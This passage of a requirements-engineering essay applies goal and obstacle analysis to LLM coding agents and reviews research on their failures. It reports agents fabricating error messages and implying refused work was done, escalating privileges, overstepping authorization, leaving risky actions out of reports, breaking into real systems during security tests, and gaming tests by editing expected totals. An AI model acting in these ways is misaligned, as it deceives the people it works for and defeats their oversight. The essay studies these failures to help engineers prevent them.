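In 70 of 86 cases where the gate refused an order from the smaller model, the agent's reply read as though it had done the work. After Zhang and colleagues changed the gate to notify the agent of a refusal in the same turn, this happened in none of 89 cases. The agent could then report the refusal, but it still had nobody to pass the problem to.

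Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, study what happens when an agent's rules block every truthful reply. The work began with an accident during a test of a banking agent based on GPT-4o. A user threatened that the connection would end unless the agent gave out some information. The agent replied three times with invented Python error messages, then resumed normal service when the user offered a one-time password. Rodríguez et al. call this constraint-evasive fabrication.

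Rodríguez and colleagues ran controlled experiments in which an agent had to help customers with their bills, but a program blocked it from opening the billing screen. They then removed its alternatives to fabricating one at a time. At the four mildest levels, the agent fabricated nothing in 360 turns, but it broke other rules, leaking data from its instructions 62 times and dropping its assigned role 26 times. Once the researchers had removed the data and started checking for departures from the role, the agent began to blame a delayed hand-off to a billing module that nobody had described to it. At two of the higher levels, it fabricated in six of eight 60-turn conversations, between one and 30 times in each.

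These experiments make fabrication look more spontaneous than it is. Some levels explicitly allowed plausible explanations or hinted at fabrication, and the level with the most fabrication supplied fragments of error messages for the agent to complete. The controlled tests used only GPT-4o. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that fabrication reinforces itself, based on the agent ignoring a correct account balance that they supplied after several false replies, but this evidence comes from six single trials.

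A comparison between departments of the simulated bank is more useful to someone writing a goal model. At the level where fabrication first appeared, agents in four of the five departments fabricated. The compliance officer did not, and Rodríguez and colleagues attribute this to its formal role, in which "I am not authorised to comment" was an acceptable reply. This is only one case, but it suggests that giving agents an acceptable way to decline could be a simple remedy.

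The bank's rules conflicted only when the agent could not open the billing screen, just as G and R2 conflict only when the defect lies in the shared rounding library. An analyst therefore has to ask, for each obstacle, what the agent could truthfully say or do without breaking a rule. If there is nothing, the agent will choose which rule to break. The 62 leaks show that an honest reply can also be harmful.

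The billing page has such a gap, because the agent cannot repair the shared library from inside its container. The prompt tells it to ask about a missing billing rule, but not about missing access, and the program that stops it at five may do so hours after it got stuck. The engineer can add a way out by weakening the requirement:

R1′: DefectReported ⇒ ◊≤7h (TestsPass ∨ BlockReported)

The symbol ∨ means "or", and BlockReported means the agent has told the engineer what prevents the repair, including which file, permission or fact is missing. Like any weakening, this one has a consequence: R1′ and A1 together no longer entail G, so somebody has to take over when the agent reports a block. The engineer can extend the agent's access or call a colleague, and if it is too late for either, the billing team holds the invoices. The report has to name the cause because the agent could otherwise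 avoid a difficult repair by reporting a block.

The engineer can't answer the agent's questions while she is in a meeting, so the prompt can allow the agent to do whatever work doesn't depend on her answer and to hand over the rest marked as unfinished.

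## Goals written in natural language

The engineer wrote the billing page in English. The formulas behind it helped her find gaps, such as the missing Maintain goal, but the agent, the colleague and the release team all work from the English text. The parts of the method that depend on logic are less effective when the goals are written this way.

### What a sentence loses

R1 and A1 entail G because the symbol TestsPass means the same thing in both formulas. In English, R1 becomes "the agent gets the tests passing by five" and A1 becomes "if the tests pass, the invoices are right". The argument now works only if "the tests pass" means the same thing in both sentences, and it may not. The first sentence is true if the tests pass once, on whatever version the agent has at the time, while the second is plausible only for a full run on the version that goes into the release. This difference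 is easy to miss because the wording is so similar. The engineer can make a persuasive argument for this refinement, but she can't prove it.

A formula helps only if somebody has defined its predicates. In the ambulance model, van Lamsweerde and Letier count an ambulance as mobilised for an incident if and only if it has a crew and its destination is the incident's location, so two people who check the same ambulance should get the same answer. "Fixed" has no such definition until somebody writes one. The support team may consider the billing defect fixed when the customer who complained has a correct invoice. The engineer considers it fixed when the code computes the right totals, and the accounts department may also want last month's wrong invoices replaced.

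Vague goals also produce vague obstacles. Suppose the engineer tells the agent to keep its changes to a reasonable size. The negated goal is that the changes are unreasonably large, and regression stops there because nobody knows a condition that every reasonable change must meet. If she set a limit of 200 lines instead, she could ask what a repair of that size requires. One requirement is that the faulty calculation occurs in only a few places, so one obstacle is that somebody has copied it into thirty files.

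### Two readings of one request

"Get the tests passing" has at least two readings, both of which a sensible colleague might adopt:

- a clean run: DefectReported ⇒ ◊≤7h NoFailures, where NoFailures means that a run of all the billing tests reports no failure;
- the same tests: for every test t, FailsThisMorning(t) ⇒ ◊≤7h PassesUnchanged(t).

| Condition | A clean run | The same tests |
|---|---|---|
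| The repair breaks a test that passed this morning | Obstacle | No obstacle |
| At noon, a colleague adds a test for an unfinished feature | Obstacle | No obstacle |
| Somebody deletes one of the failing tests | No obstacle | Obstacle |
| One of the expected totals is wrong | No obstacle, since the agent can correct the test | The test passes only if the code is wrong |

If an engineer has one reading in mind and the agent adopts the other, the engineer will prepare for the wrong obstacles. Writing the formulas also reveals a gap in the second reading, which is satisfied even if each test passes at some point but they never all pass at once.

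R1 on the billing page requires "every billing test" to pass, which is closer to a clean run. The colleague's comparison of the expected totals with the contracts covers the last row of the table. Nobody has decided what happens to the test a colleague adds at noon.

### What an informal goal model keeps

Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe each KAOS goal in two layers. The outer layer has a name, an English definition, the objects the goal concerns, and its links to other goals. The inner layer is an optional formula, and only refinements with formulas need a proof. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also offer heuristics for finding obstacles as "a cheap, informal alternative to formal techniques".

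One of these heuristics uses the category of the goal. For an accuracy goal, the analyst looks for ways the software's information about the world can be wrong. G is an accuracy goal, so the analyst might look for contracts that changed last month. For a security goal, the analyst looks for threats, such as the disclosure or corruption of data. A rule that only the billing team may see information about customers' debts is a security goal, and a comment in the issue tracker could reveal that information to others.

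The informal version is convenient but less accurate and less complete. As with the checklist, nothing guarantees that a suggested condition meets the definition of an obstacle. Nobody can prove that an informal list of obstacles is complete either, because domain-completeness is itself an entailment. The informal version is hardest to defend for safety and security goals, where van Lamsweerde and Letier want the search to be exhaustive.

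A goal model written in English still lists each assumption and the party responsible for it, and the analyst can still ask what would make the assumption false. The team that maintains the tests is responsible for A1, which would be false if, for example, an expected total were out of date or the tests left out a currency. Looking for a responsible party also exposes some vague goals, because a party can only be responsible for a goal it can monitor. If nobody could tell whether a change is of reasonable size, the goal needs more work.

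Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, argue that such gaps matter more when a language model writes the software. An experienced developer may question an unclear requirement, whereas a model may choose one interpretation and repeat it in the code, the tests and the documentation. The billing agent could misread a rounding rule in this way, and its new test would then pass despite the mistake. However, this is a position article, and how often agents ask about unclear requirements has to be measured.

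### When agents ask and when they guess

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models could already do at least in part and removed one or two pieces of information from each. The tasks came from benchmarks of office work, tool use and code repair. A language model chose the pieces, classified them as goals, constraints, inputs or context, and rated how essential and how guessable each one was. Pu and colleagues ran agents on the shortened tasks and kept 285 in a planned mix: some that the agents never solved, some with varying results, and some in which the agents filled the gap themselves. In the main experiment, agents worked both with and without a tool for asking a simulated user, who answered only questions about the missing pieces.

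| Model | Tool use: attempts with a question | Tool use: tasks solved without and with the tool | Code repair: attempts with a question | Code repair: tasks solved without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. These models had solved between 87% and 100% of the original tool-use tasks, but the size of the drop partly reflects which tasks Pu and colleagues kept. How often the models asked questions is more informative. All three asked less often about code, perhaps because an agent can find many missing details in the repository. Sonnet 4.5 hardly asked and still solved the most code tasks without help.

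Across 300 attempts at the tool-use tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when a short note in the system prompt described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when the note described a busy executive. The answers raised its average partial score by 25.6 points with the first note and 16.7 with the second.

A wrong guess does more harm when the agent can delete or restart things. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built UnderSpecBench from 69 families of routine operations tasks, such as deleting a stale branch or rolling back a release. Within a family, only the instruction varies. Its 32 versions differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how uniquely they identify the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would spread to shared systems (two levels), which makes 2,208 prompts. Five combinations of model and agent program ran the prompts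 with no person confirming their actions. For each run, a program compared the system before and after and recorded two kinds of violation separately. An agent hit a wrong target if it changed something other than the intended object, and it was over scope if it did more than the task needed, for example by using too broad a command.

Depending on the combination, between 27.0% and 46.3% of all runs included at least one violation. Ji and colleagues' headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Among those runs, how clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When the instruction named the target in full, 67.9% of runs were correct and 9.6% acted on a wrong target. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", 8.6% were correct and 75.1% acted on a wrong target, while over-scope actions rose from 31.4% to 87.0%. Unclear wording about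 the action did less harm. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread to shared systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would not (65.5%).

Whether an agent asked depended largely on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs in one agent program and 44% in another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs inside OpenAI's program, Codex, but in only 11% inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking explains the difference, but did not test this. Agents asked more as the target became vaguer, probably because an agent that sees four old branches has an obvious question to ask.

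In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished finishing a task from obeying its rules. They adapted 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six incomplete ones in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models on every version three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that run an agent's loop), for 20,160 runs in total, and nobody answered the agents' questions.

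| Version of the task | Finished | Obeyed the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row shows why a missing constraint is dangerous. An agent usually stops or fails when its goal is missing, and the principal notices, but it finishes as often as before when a constraint is missing. The zero in that row is not evidence of misconduct, because Huang and colleagues scored the agents against rules that the request did not mention and gave them tools that broke those rules.

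Averaged over the incomplete versions, agents asked questions in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues gave each run with a question the average result of the complete version. By this estimate, answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about them.

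In these results, a vague instruction is better than none when nobody answers the agent's questions, since missing information lowered success more than ambiguity did for goals, context and constraints alike. When someone does answer, the estimated success rate is higher with a missing goal (36.6%) than with an ambiguous one (31.6%). Pu and colleagues similarly noticed that agents often made confident wrong assumptions when a detail was replaced with a phrase such as "the file", whereas deleting the detail could prompt a question. A principal who is available to answer may therefore do better to leave an obvious gap than to fill it with a vague phrase.

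### From the goal to the check

Somebody translates a goal a second time when they turn it into a check. The request and the tests are then separate descriptions of the same goal, often written by different people, and they can conflict. OpenAI has audited two coding benchmarks for such conflicts. Both take their tasks from real software projects, give the model a description of the problem, and grade its solution with tests it never sees.

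*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%), which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not ask for. One task described a single problem with a function in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests covered all three reported problems that the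 original change had fixed.

A model can still pass such tests if it learned the answer during training. In one task, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of them. Software agents supervised by humans judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, and in a separate review, engineers working five to a task judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories,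 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

These findings concern the half of the accuracy goal that the engineer left out of her proof, DefectFixed ⇒ TestsPass. OpenAI has a stake in them because its own models failed many of the tasks, but anyone can check the published examples.

A1, the other half, is false when tests are too weak. The first audit could hardly detect this because it looked only at tasks that a model often failed. In the second, the engineers chose weak coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review chose it in 4.1%. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li et al., 2025) cites a retest of SWE-bench fixes that had looked right, in which 29.6% were wrong or broke something else. This figure counts fixes and OpenAI's figures count tasks, so comparing them does not show which half fails more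 often.

The code-repair tasks in LHAW come from SWE-Bench Pro. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that three models had each solved at least once. This filter should have removed most tasks with overly strict tests, but it would not have removed tasks with weak tests.

### Which gaps refinement would expose

Nobody seems to have applied goal refinement to these benchmarks, so the number of gaps it would have exposed is a matter of judgement. It would probably have caught the SymPy mismatch, because an analyst who asks WHY about each test would find that some serve no goal in the description, and would then have to add the goals or drop the tests.

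An unclear target is fairly easy to spot in a KAOS goal, because the goal lists the objects it concerns. To write "delete the old branch" as a KAOS goal, an engineer has to state the assumption that there is only one old branch, which anyone with access to the repository can check in a few seconds.

For get_annotation, the result depends on how detailed the assumptions are. "Every correct repair defines a function called get_annotation" is obviously false, but an analyst would write it only after examining that test. "Every correct repair passes the tests" is easier to write, and most readers would accept it without question. Weak tests have the same problem. The engineer can see from A1 that somebody must vouch for the tests, but not which case the tests leave out.

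Refinement is worst at finding missing constraints. A rule against reading confidential files plays no part in the proof that the defect gets fixed, so an analyst who refines G has no reason to add it. Obstacle analysis of G also misses the rule, because an agent that reads those files can still fix the defect. R2 is on the billing page only because the engineer thought of the other teams and gave the rule a separate parent goal. To find more such rules, she would have to start from the people whom the agent's work could affect, as Doshi and colleagues do. She can't rely on the agent to ask about them, since agents in AM-Bench rarely asked about constraints.

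The containers partly make up for this, because they also block changes outside the repository that nobody thought to forbid.

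## Open tool environments and false assumptions

The containers limit what the agent's shell can change, but they don't help the engineer foresee what the agent will run into. For that she needs a description of the environment, which is very hard to write for a shell.

### Why obstacle analysis needs a domain theory

A domain theory, called Dom in the formulas, is the set of domain properties the analyst has written down. Regression, the consistency check and domain-completeness all depend on it. The engineer found the missing-password obstacle only because she knew the billing tests read from a protected database. If her domain theory were poor, she could prove a list of obstacles complete and still miss most of the actual obstacles.

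The classical examples have domains small enough to describe. The safety software in the nuclear plant reads a pressure and two buttons and sends one signal, and the designers settle these inputs and outputs before anybody writes the program. Nobody can list the inputs and outputs of an agent with a shell, because the machine holds thousands of files and processes, the agent can write and run new programs, and other people and their scripts change things while the agent works. A browser adds every page and form on the web.

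The list also grows during the task. A configuration file may contain the address of a server the engineer has never heard of, a log may contain a password for it, and a newly installed package brings new commands. These additions may change what the agent can monitor and control, and so which goals it can take on.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work through a command line. It uses A(τ, E) for the set of unstated assumptions on which a successful run τ in an environment E depends. The set depends on the run as well as the environment. For example, a billing agent that corrects the rounding code by hand relies on different facts from one that installs a newer version of a currency package. Because the goal model lets the agent choose its own plan, the engineer doesn't know which facts to write down.

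### Adding one tool to the billing task

Suppose the test server has been unreliable, and the engineer gives the agent a console for it. The agent can now restart the server, cancel test runs and change how many processors each run gets. An outage is less of a problem than before, since the agent can deal with it. But the console also adds obstacles:

- a restart interrupts another team's test run, which obstructs the goal that the other teams' systems keep working;
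- a restart clears the sample invoices that the billing tests read, so the tests fail for a reason that has nothing to do with the code;
- a changed setting stays in place after tonight, and next week's runs behave differently.

The console also invalidates a domain property. The engineer had assumed that a complete test run takes 40 minutes whatever the agent does, so the agent would need a finished version by 4:20 to meet its five o'clock deadline. With the console, the agent can give its own runs more processors by taking them from other teams, and finish in 15 minutes. The engineer therefore has to remove the 40-minute property from Dom and re-examine every obstacle she derived from it. The agent can also now cancel other teams' runs when its own keep losing their place to them, whereas before it could only wait.

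R2 forbids all this because the server is outside the repository. But the engineer relied on the containers to enforce R2, and they can't restrict the console, which acts on the server from outside them. She would need a narrower console that allows a restart only when a separate monitor reports an outage.

### When nobody has specified a resolution

When a language-model agent meets an unforeseen error, it usually tries something else, whereas a conventional program usually stops. The agent is then choosing a resolution, which is the analyst's job in obstacle analysis, and it may not know about the other goals that the resolution affects. Suppose the database rejects the agent's password and nobody has specified a response. The agent could ask the engineer, or it could find a colleague's password in an old version of a script and use that. Using the colleague's password would let the tests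 run and might well satisfy R1, but nobody authorized the agent to use that account.

The right response depends on the kind of error. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a dropped connection will probably clear, but an agent cannot fix a denied permission and should stop and tell the user. A missing file has no single correct response, because the agent may need to try another path, run another command or tell the user. To specify the response, an analyst therefore has to know what each file is for.

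In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do in such situations. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching one from a website, and simulated seven ordinary errors, with no attacker involved. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agent did at least one thing they rated medium or high risk, such as searching unrelated directories, emailing a stranger or weakening a security setting. They found only one such action in 406 successful runs without the errors, so the errors clearly led to the risky actions.

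In one scenario tested by Jha and colleagues, the user asked for a summary of a file that the agent's account could not read, on a machine where that account could take administrator rights without a password. GPT-5 escalated its privileges in 14 of 18 runs in an agent program called Magentic-One, but in only one of 18 in another program, Claw Code. The agents left about half of all risky actions out of their final reports, and more reasoning effort did not make these actions less common.

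A language model classified the runs. Human experts agreed with its labels on 96.5% of a sample of behaviours, but a second model agreed with it only 82% of the time on whether a run contained any risky action, so the exact share of risky runs depends on the classifier. Several of the agents also had unrestricted access to files and the shell, though Jha and colleagues argue that many people use them this way.

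### Completion and authorization

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, test whether agents stay within what their principal asked for. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent overstepped and turned each into a contract with three parts: the instruction, the completion criteria, and the unauthorized actions. In one contract, the principal asks the agent to find the cause of a compilation error and consult a forum, but posting there from the principal's account is unauthorized. In KAOS terms, the completion criteria belong to an Achieve goal and the unauthorized actions to an Avoid goal.

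Zhang and colleagues expanded the cases into 286 tasks and ran each with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent programs. They left the forbidden actions technically possible, made sure the agent could complete each task without them, and provided a simulated principal who answered questions. They judged completion and authorization separately.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
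| Completed, within authorization | 5,118 | 74.6% |
| Completed, beyond authorization | 1,209 | 17.6% |
| Not completed, within authorization | 431 | 6.3% |
| Not completed, beyond authorization | 106 | 1.5% |

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. A success check based only on completion would have passed most of the runs in which they overstepped. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and program, the completion rate did not correlate with the rate of overstepping. GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed about 95% of their tasks, but GLM 5.3 overstepped more often.

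Overall, models overstepped at almost the same rate at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). But at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less (13.9%, compared with 17.0% at low effort) and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more (19.6%, compared with 16.2%). Setting a model to think for longer therefore doesn't replace telling it the limits of its authority.

Each task includes some pressure to overstep. Many of these pressures are obstacles in the sense used here, such as a tool that works differently from its documentation or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures like these (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted false instructions (17.6%).

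Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. This doesn't follow for everyday work, because they built the tasks from known cases of overstepping and added a pressure to each. But they counted only the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so they may have missed others. The runs also lasted about five minutes at most, and longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to overstep.

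Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the principal before completing the task, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, since more cautious runs may contain both more questions and fewer violations. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the principal, it made contact only after its first forbidden action.

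### Five kinds of violation

In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) classify what goes wrong inside an agent when the user means well and the tools work as described. They studied real runs that had become unsafe and identified five constraints that an agent must satisfy throughout a task. The billing examples here are not from the paper.

| Constraint | Question | Violation in the billing task |
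|---|---|---|
| Goal | Did the principal authorize this action? | The agent also upgrades a package that has nothing to do with the defect |
| Capability | Do the tools and permissions support it? | The agent tries to correct a record through a read-only account |
| Factual | Does the evidence support what the agent claims about the world? | The agent states a customer's discount without having found it |
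| Procedural | Has the agent taken the required steps first? | The agent merges a patch before the colleague has recalculated the invoices |
| State | Does the agent know how far the task has got? | The agent reports a clean test run after the server returned an error |

An engineer who has no domain theory can use the table as a checklist, because its questions don't depend on a list of tools. She can ask all five about the new console. Capability violations correspond to KAOS's unrealisable goals, and factual and state violations correspond to failed accuracy goals. Like van Lamsweerde and Letier's checklist, this one isn't guaranteed to be complete.

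Wang and colleagues used HINTBench, a set of 596 recorded runs, to test whether a model can find violations after a run has ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at recognising which runs were unsafe. It scored 36 at finding the unsafe steps and naming the exact type of violation, even though a step within three of the right one counted as correct. Most of the unsafe runs are synthetic, made by inserting failures into safe ones, so the benchmark doesn't measure how common each kind of failure is in practice.

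### When an assumption fails during the task

Singh and colleagues tested what agents do when one of their assumptions is false. They took tasks that a model had solved, identified an assumption behind each solution, and changed the environment to make that assumption false. For example, a directory that one solution wrote to became read-only. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and an adapted one succeeded. They did not tell the agents about the changes.

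The average success rate across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the easiest of three task sets, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the next, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the hardest. When Singh and colleagues used the instructions for the easiest set to describe the change, without advice on how to handle it, the agents recovered 71.7% of the loss on average. Writing down a domain property therefore helps an agent considerably, if somebody knows the property.

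Agents often saw the evidence but did not use it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something had changed in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The weaker models more often repeated what had already failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in failed runs. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the agent's false belief before the failure became visible, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven.

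Singh and colleagues changed one thing at a time in fairly short tasks, so their results are weak evidence about long projects in which several assumptions fail together. They also measured only whether the agent completed the task. In their example, an agent adapts successfully if it makes the read-only directory writable again, but that would be overstepping if an administrator had locked the directory on purpose. The same action can count as a success in this study and as a violation in the authorization benchmark, and the agent can't always tell from the environment alone whether the action is allowed. An engineer who knows why the directory is locked can tell, and a goal model is a good place to record the reason.

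### A test environment that was not isolated

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes what happened when a prompt stated a false assumption about the environment as fact. Anthropic was testing its Claude models on security exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional computer and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment. In six runs, models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

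Anthropic found these runs by searching 141,006 transcripts after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face (covered in a later section). The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

In KAOS terms, the isolation of the test environment was an assumption that whoever configured the machines was responsible for, but Anthropic treated it as a domain property. Anthropic writes that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped. The billing page lists the same kind of check for the database login. The prompt also did not limit where the models could search. An Avoid goal naming the systems in scope would have applied even if the assumption was false, and Anthropic thinks such a statement would probably have prevented the incidents.

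The models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

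In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar or worse severity. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible. It tried eight times to exit the task, could not, and then looked for other ways to complete it, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. R1′ closes this gap in the billing page, since an agent that can't report a block is likely to find a resolution of its own.

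The false belief does not fully explain the incidents. In July, Anthropic judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, according to SC Media, it also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still took unauthorized actions. So far, most of the analysis of the four incidents is Anthropic's own, but the company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

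### Partial remedies and their costs

The engineer can make the environment small enough to describe. If she replaces the shell with three commands, one each for editing a file in the repository, running the billing tests and commenting on a bug report, she can list every action the agent can take. Obstacle analysis then works much as it does for the nuclear plant. But the agent can no longer install a missing package or write a script that compares invoices, so some repairs will fail. A smaller environment also makes security tests less realistic, and Anthropic calls for a discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

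A small environment helps only if its description is accurate. Anthropic and Irregular believed theirs was sealed. According to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*, Anthropic has since moved high-risk environments to stronger isolation and requires evaluators to try to break their sealed environments before using them. It also paused external security testing for about a month. The engineer could run a simpler version of this test by attempting a few forbidden changes from inside the container before starting the agent.

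Permissions reduce how much she has to predict. A container that blocks changes outside the repository does so whether the agent is looking for a password, working around a dead server or following a plan nobody imagined. Setting permissions is probably the best use of her time for tonight's task. But permissions control what an agent can do, and its authority often depends on why it acts. For example, an agent that may read the database to run tests can also read it for other purposes. A block is also a new obstacle, and the agent may look for a way around it. The summary task in *Agent Meltdowns* shows what happens when the agent can remove the block, since the file was protected from the agent's account but the same account could lift the protection.

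The engineer can therefore add a default for every obstacle that is not on her page. The agent may retry or try another approach inside the repository, and otherwise reports that it is blocked. With this default, the agent will sometimes stop at a problem it could have solved harmlessly. A step limit has a similar drawback. Jha and colleagues found that risky runs were longer on average, but when they simulated stopping agents after a certain number of steps, the agents completed far fewer tasks.

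She can also rank obstacles by severity and work on the worst outcomes first, as the plan to hold tonight's invoices does for wrong bills. However, ranking by harm neglects violations that do no obvious damage. In the authorization benchmark, 36.6% of the overstepping occurred in tasks where the forbidden action caused no direct harm to safety or privacy. A principal may object to an agent posting under her name even if the post is harmless.

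An obstacle's severity is also hard to judge in advance. While Jha and colleagues were setting up their study, they asked an agent for a text file that did not exist on a researcher's website. The agent searched for it elsewhere and read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories, including a safety benchmark that contained requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security. An analyst ranking obstacles by severity would have put a missing text file near the bottom.

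## Specification gaming as an obstacle the analyst missed

The assumptions in the previous section failed because of something in the environment, such as a locked directory or a test machine with internet access. An agent can also make an assumption false through its own actions, and specification gaming often takes this form in a goal model.

### Gaming in the goal model

Take the billing agent that replaces the expected totals in the tests with the wrong ones the code computes, and suppose that it does so at noon. In this history:

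- R1, DefectReported ⇒ ◊≤7h TestsPass, holds, because the tests pass two hours after the report;
- A1, TestsPass ⇒ DefectFixed, is false from noon on;
- G, DefectReported ⇒ ◊≤8h DefectFixed, fails.

The proof that R1 and A1 entail G is still valid, but one of its premises is false in this history, so the engineer can't use it to determine whether G holds there.

Obstacle analysis finds this class of failure in one step. A1 requires DefectFixed to hold at every moment when TestsPass holds, so its negation is

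◊(TestsPass ∧ ¬DefectFixed)

The obstacle is that at some point the tests pass while the defect remains. An engineer can derive this without knowing anything about test software, and she can easily describe a scenario in which it happens. She can still miss it if she never writes A1 down, as with the one-sentence request, or if she writes it down but finds it too obvious to negate.

The obstacle also covers honest mistakes, such as misunderstanding the rounding rule, because it describes a state of the world regardless of its cause.

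Finding the particular ways of gaming is harder. Regression through A1 uses conditions that a fixed defect requires, such as the code applying the right rounding rule. The resulting obstacle is that the tests pass while the code applies a wrong rule. From this, the engineer learns what is wrong with the code but not why the tests still pass. To find out why, the engineer needs domain properties about the tests: what makes the test runner report a pass, which files it reads, and which of its settings can skip a test. Most engineers know only some of this, and the agent may know more.

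### Why a list of bans stays incomplete

The completion procedure asks whether the goal can fail when none of the listed obstacles occurs. Here the goal under analysis is A1. Suppose the engineer's list contains only the edited tests, and she forbids the agent to edit them. The remaining case is

◊(TestsPass ∧ ¬DefectFixed ∧ ¬TestsEdited)

This is possible, because the agent can still write code that returns the expected totals for exactly the tested invoices, which programmers call special-casing. The engineer forbids it too and forms the next remainder:

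◊(TestsPass ∧ ¬DefectFixed ∧ ¬TestsEdited ∧ ¬SpecialCased)

The agent could also game the specification, for example by changing a setting so that the runner skips the failing tests. The analyst can keep listing such obstacles for as long as she likes.

Bans on particular ways of gaming the tests can't rule out every repair that passes them without fixing the defect. A correct repair could be changed to round credit notes in Swiss francs the wrong way. If no test covers such credit notes, every test still passes, nobody has edited a test or a setting, and the code doesn't treat the tested invoices differently from others. The same construction works for any finite set of tests that leaves out some kind of invoice, and it satisfies every ban on what the agent may do to the tests, the runner or the code. A ban on wrong totals for untested invoices would exclude it, but that ban only restates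 DefectFixed.

In the runway example, one more domain property closed the set of obstacles. Its counterpart here would be

TestsPass ∧ ¬TestsEdited ∧ ¬SpecialCased ∧ … ⇒ DefectFixed

The runway property is at least believable, since only a few things stop an aeroplane's wheels from turning. The billing version is false however many bans replace the dots. (The Swiss franc error is an honest bug, so it proves only that the set cannot close. Whether agents keep finding new ways to game is a question for experiments.)

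A few tasks don't have this problem. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of proving a precisely stated theorem with a sound proof checker, where an accepted proof is exactly what the principal wanted. The assumption "if the checker accepts the proof, the theorem holds" is close to a domain property, provided the agent can't change the theorem's statement or the checker.

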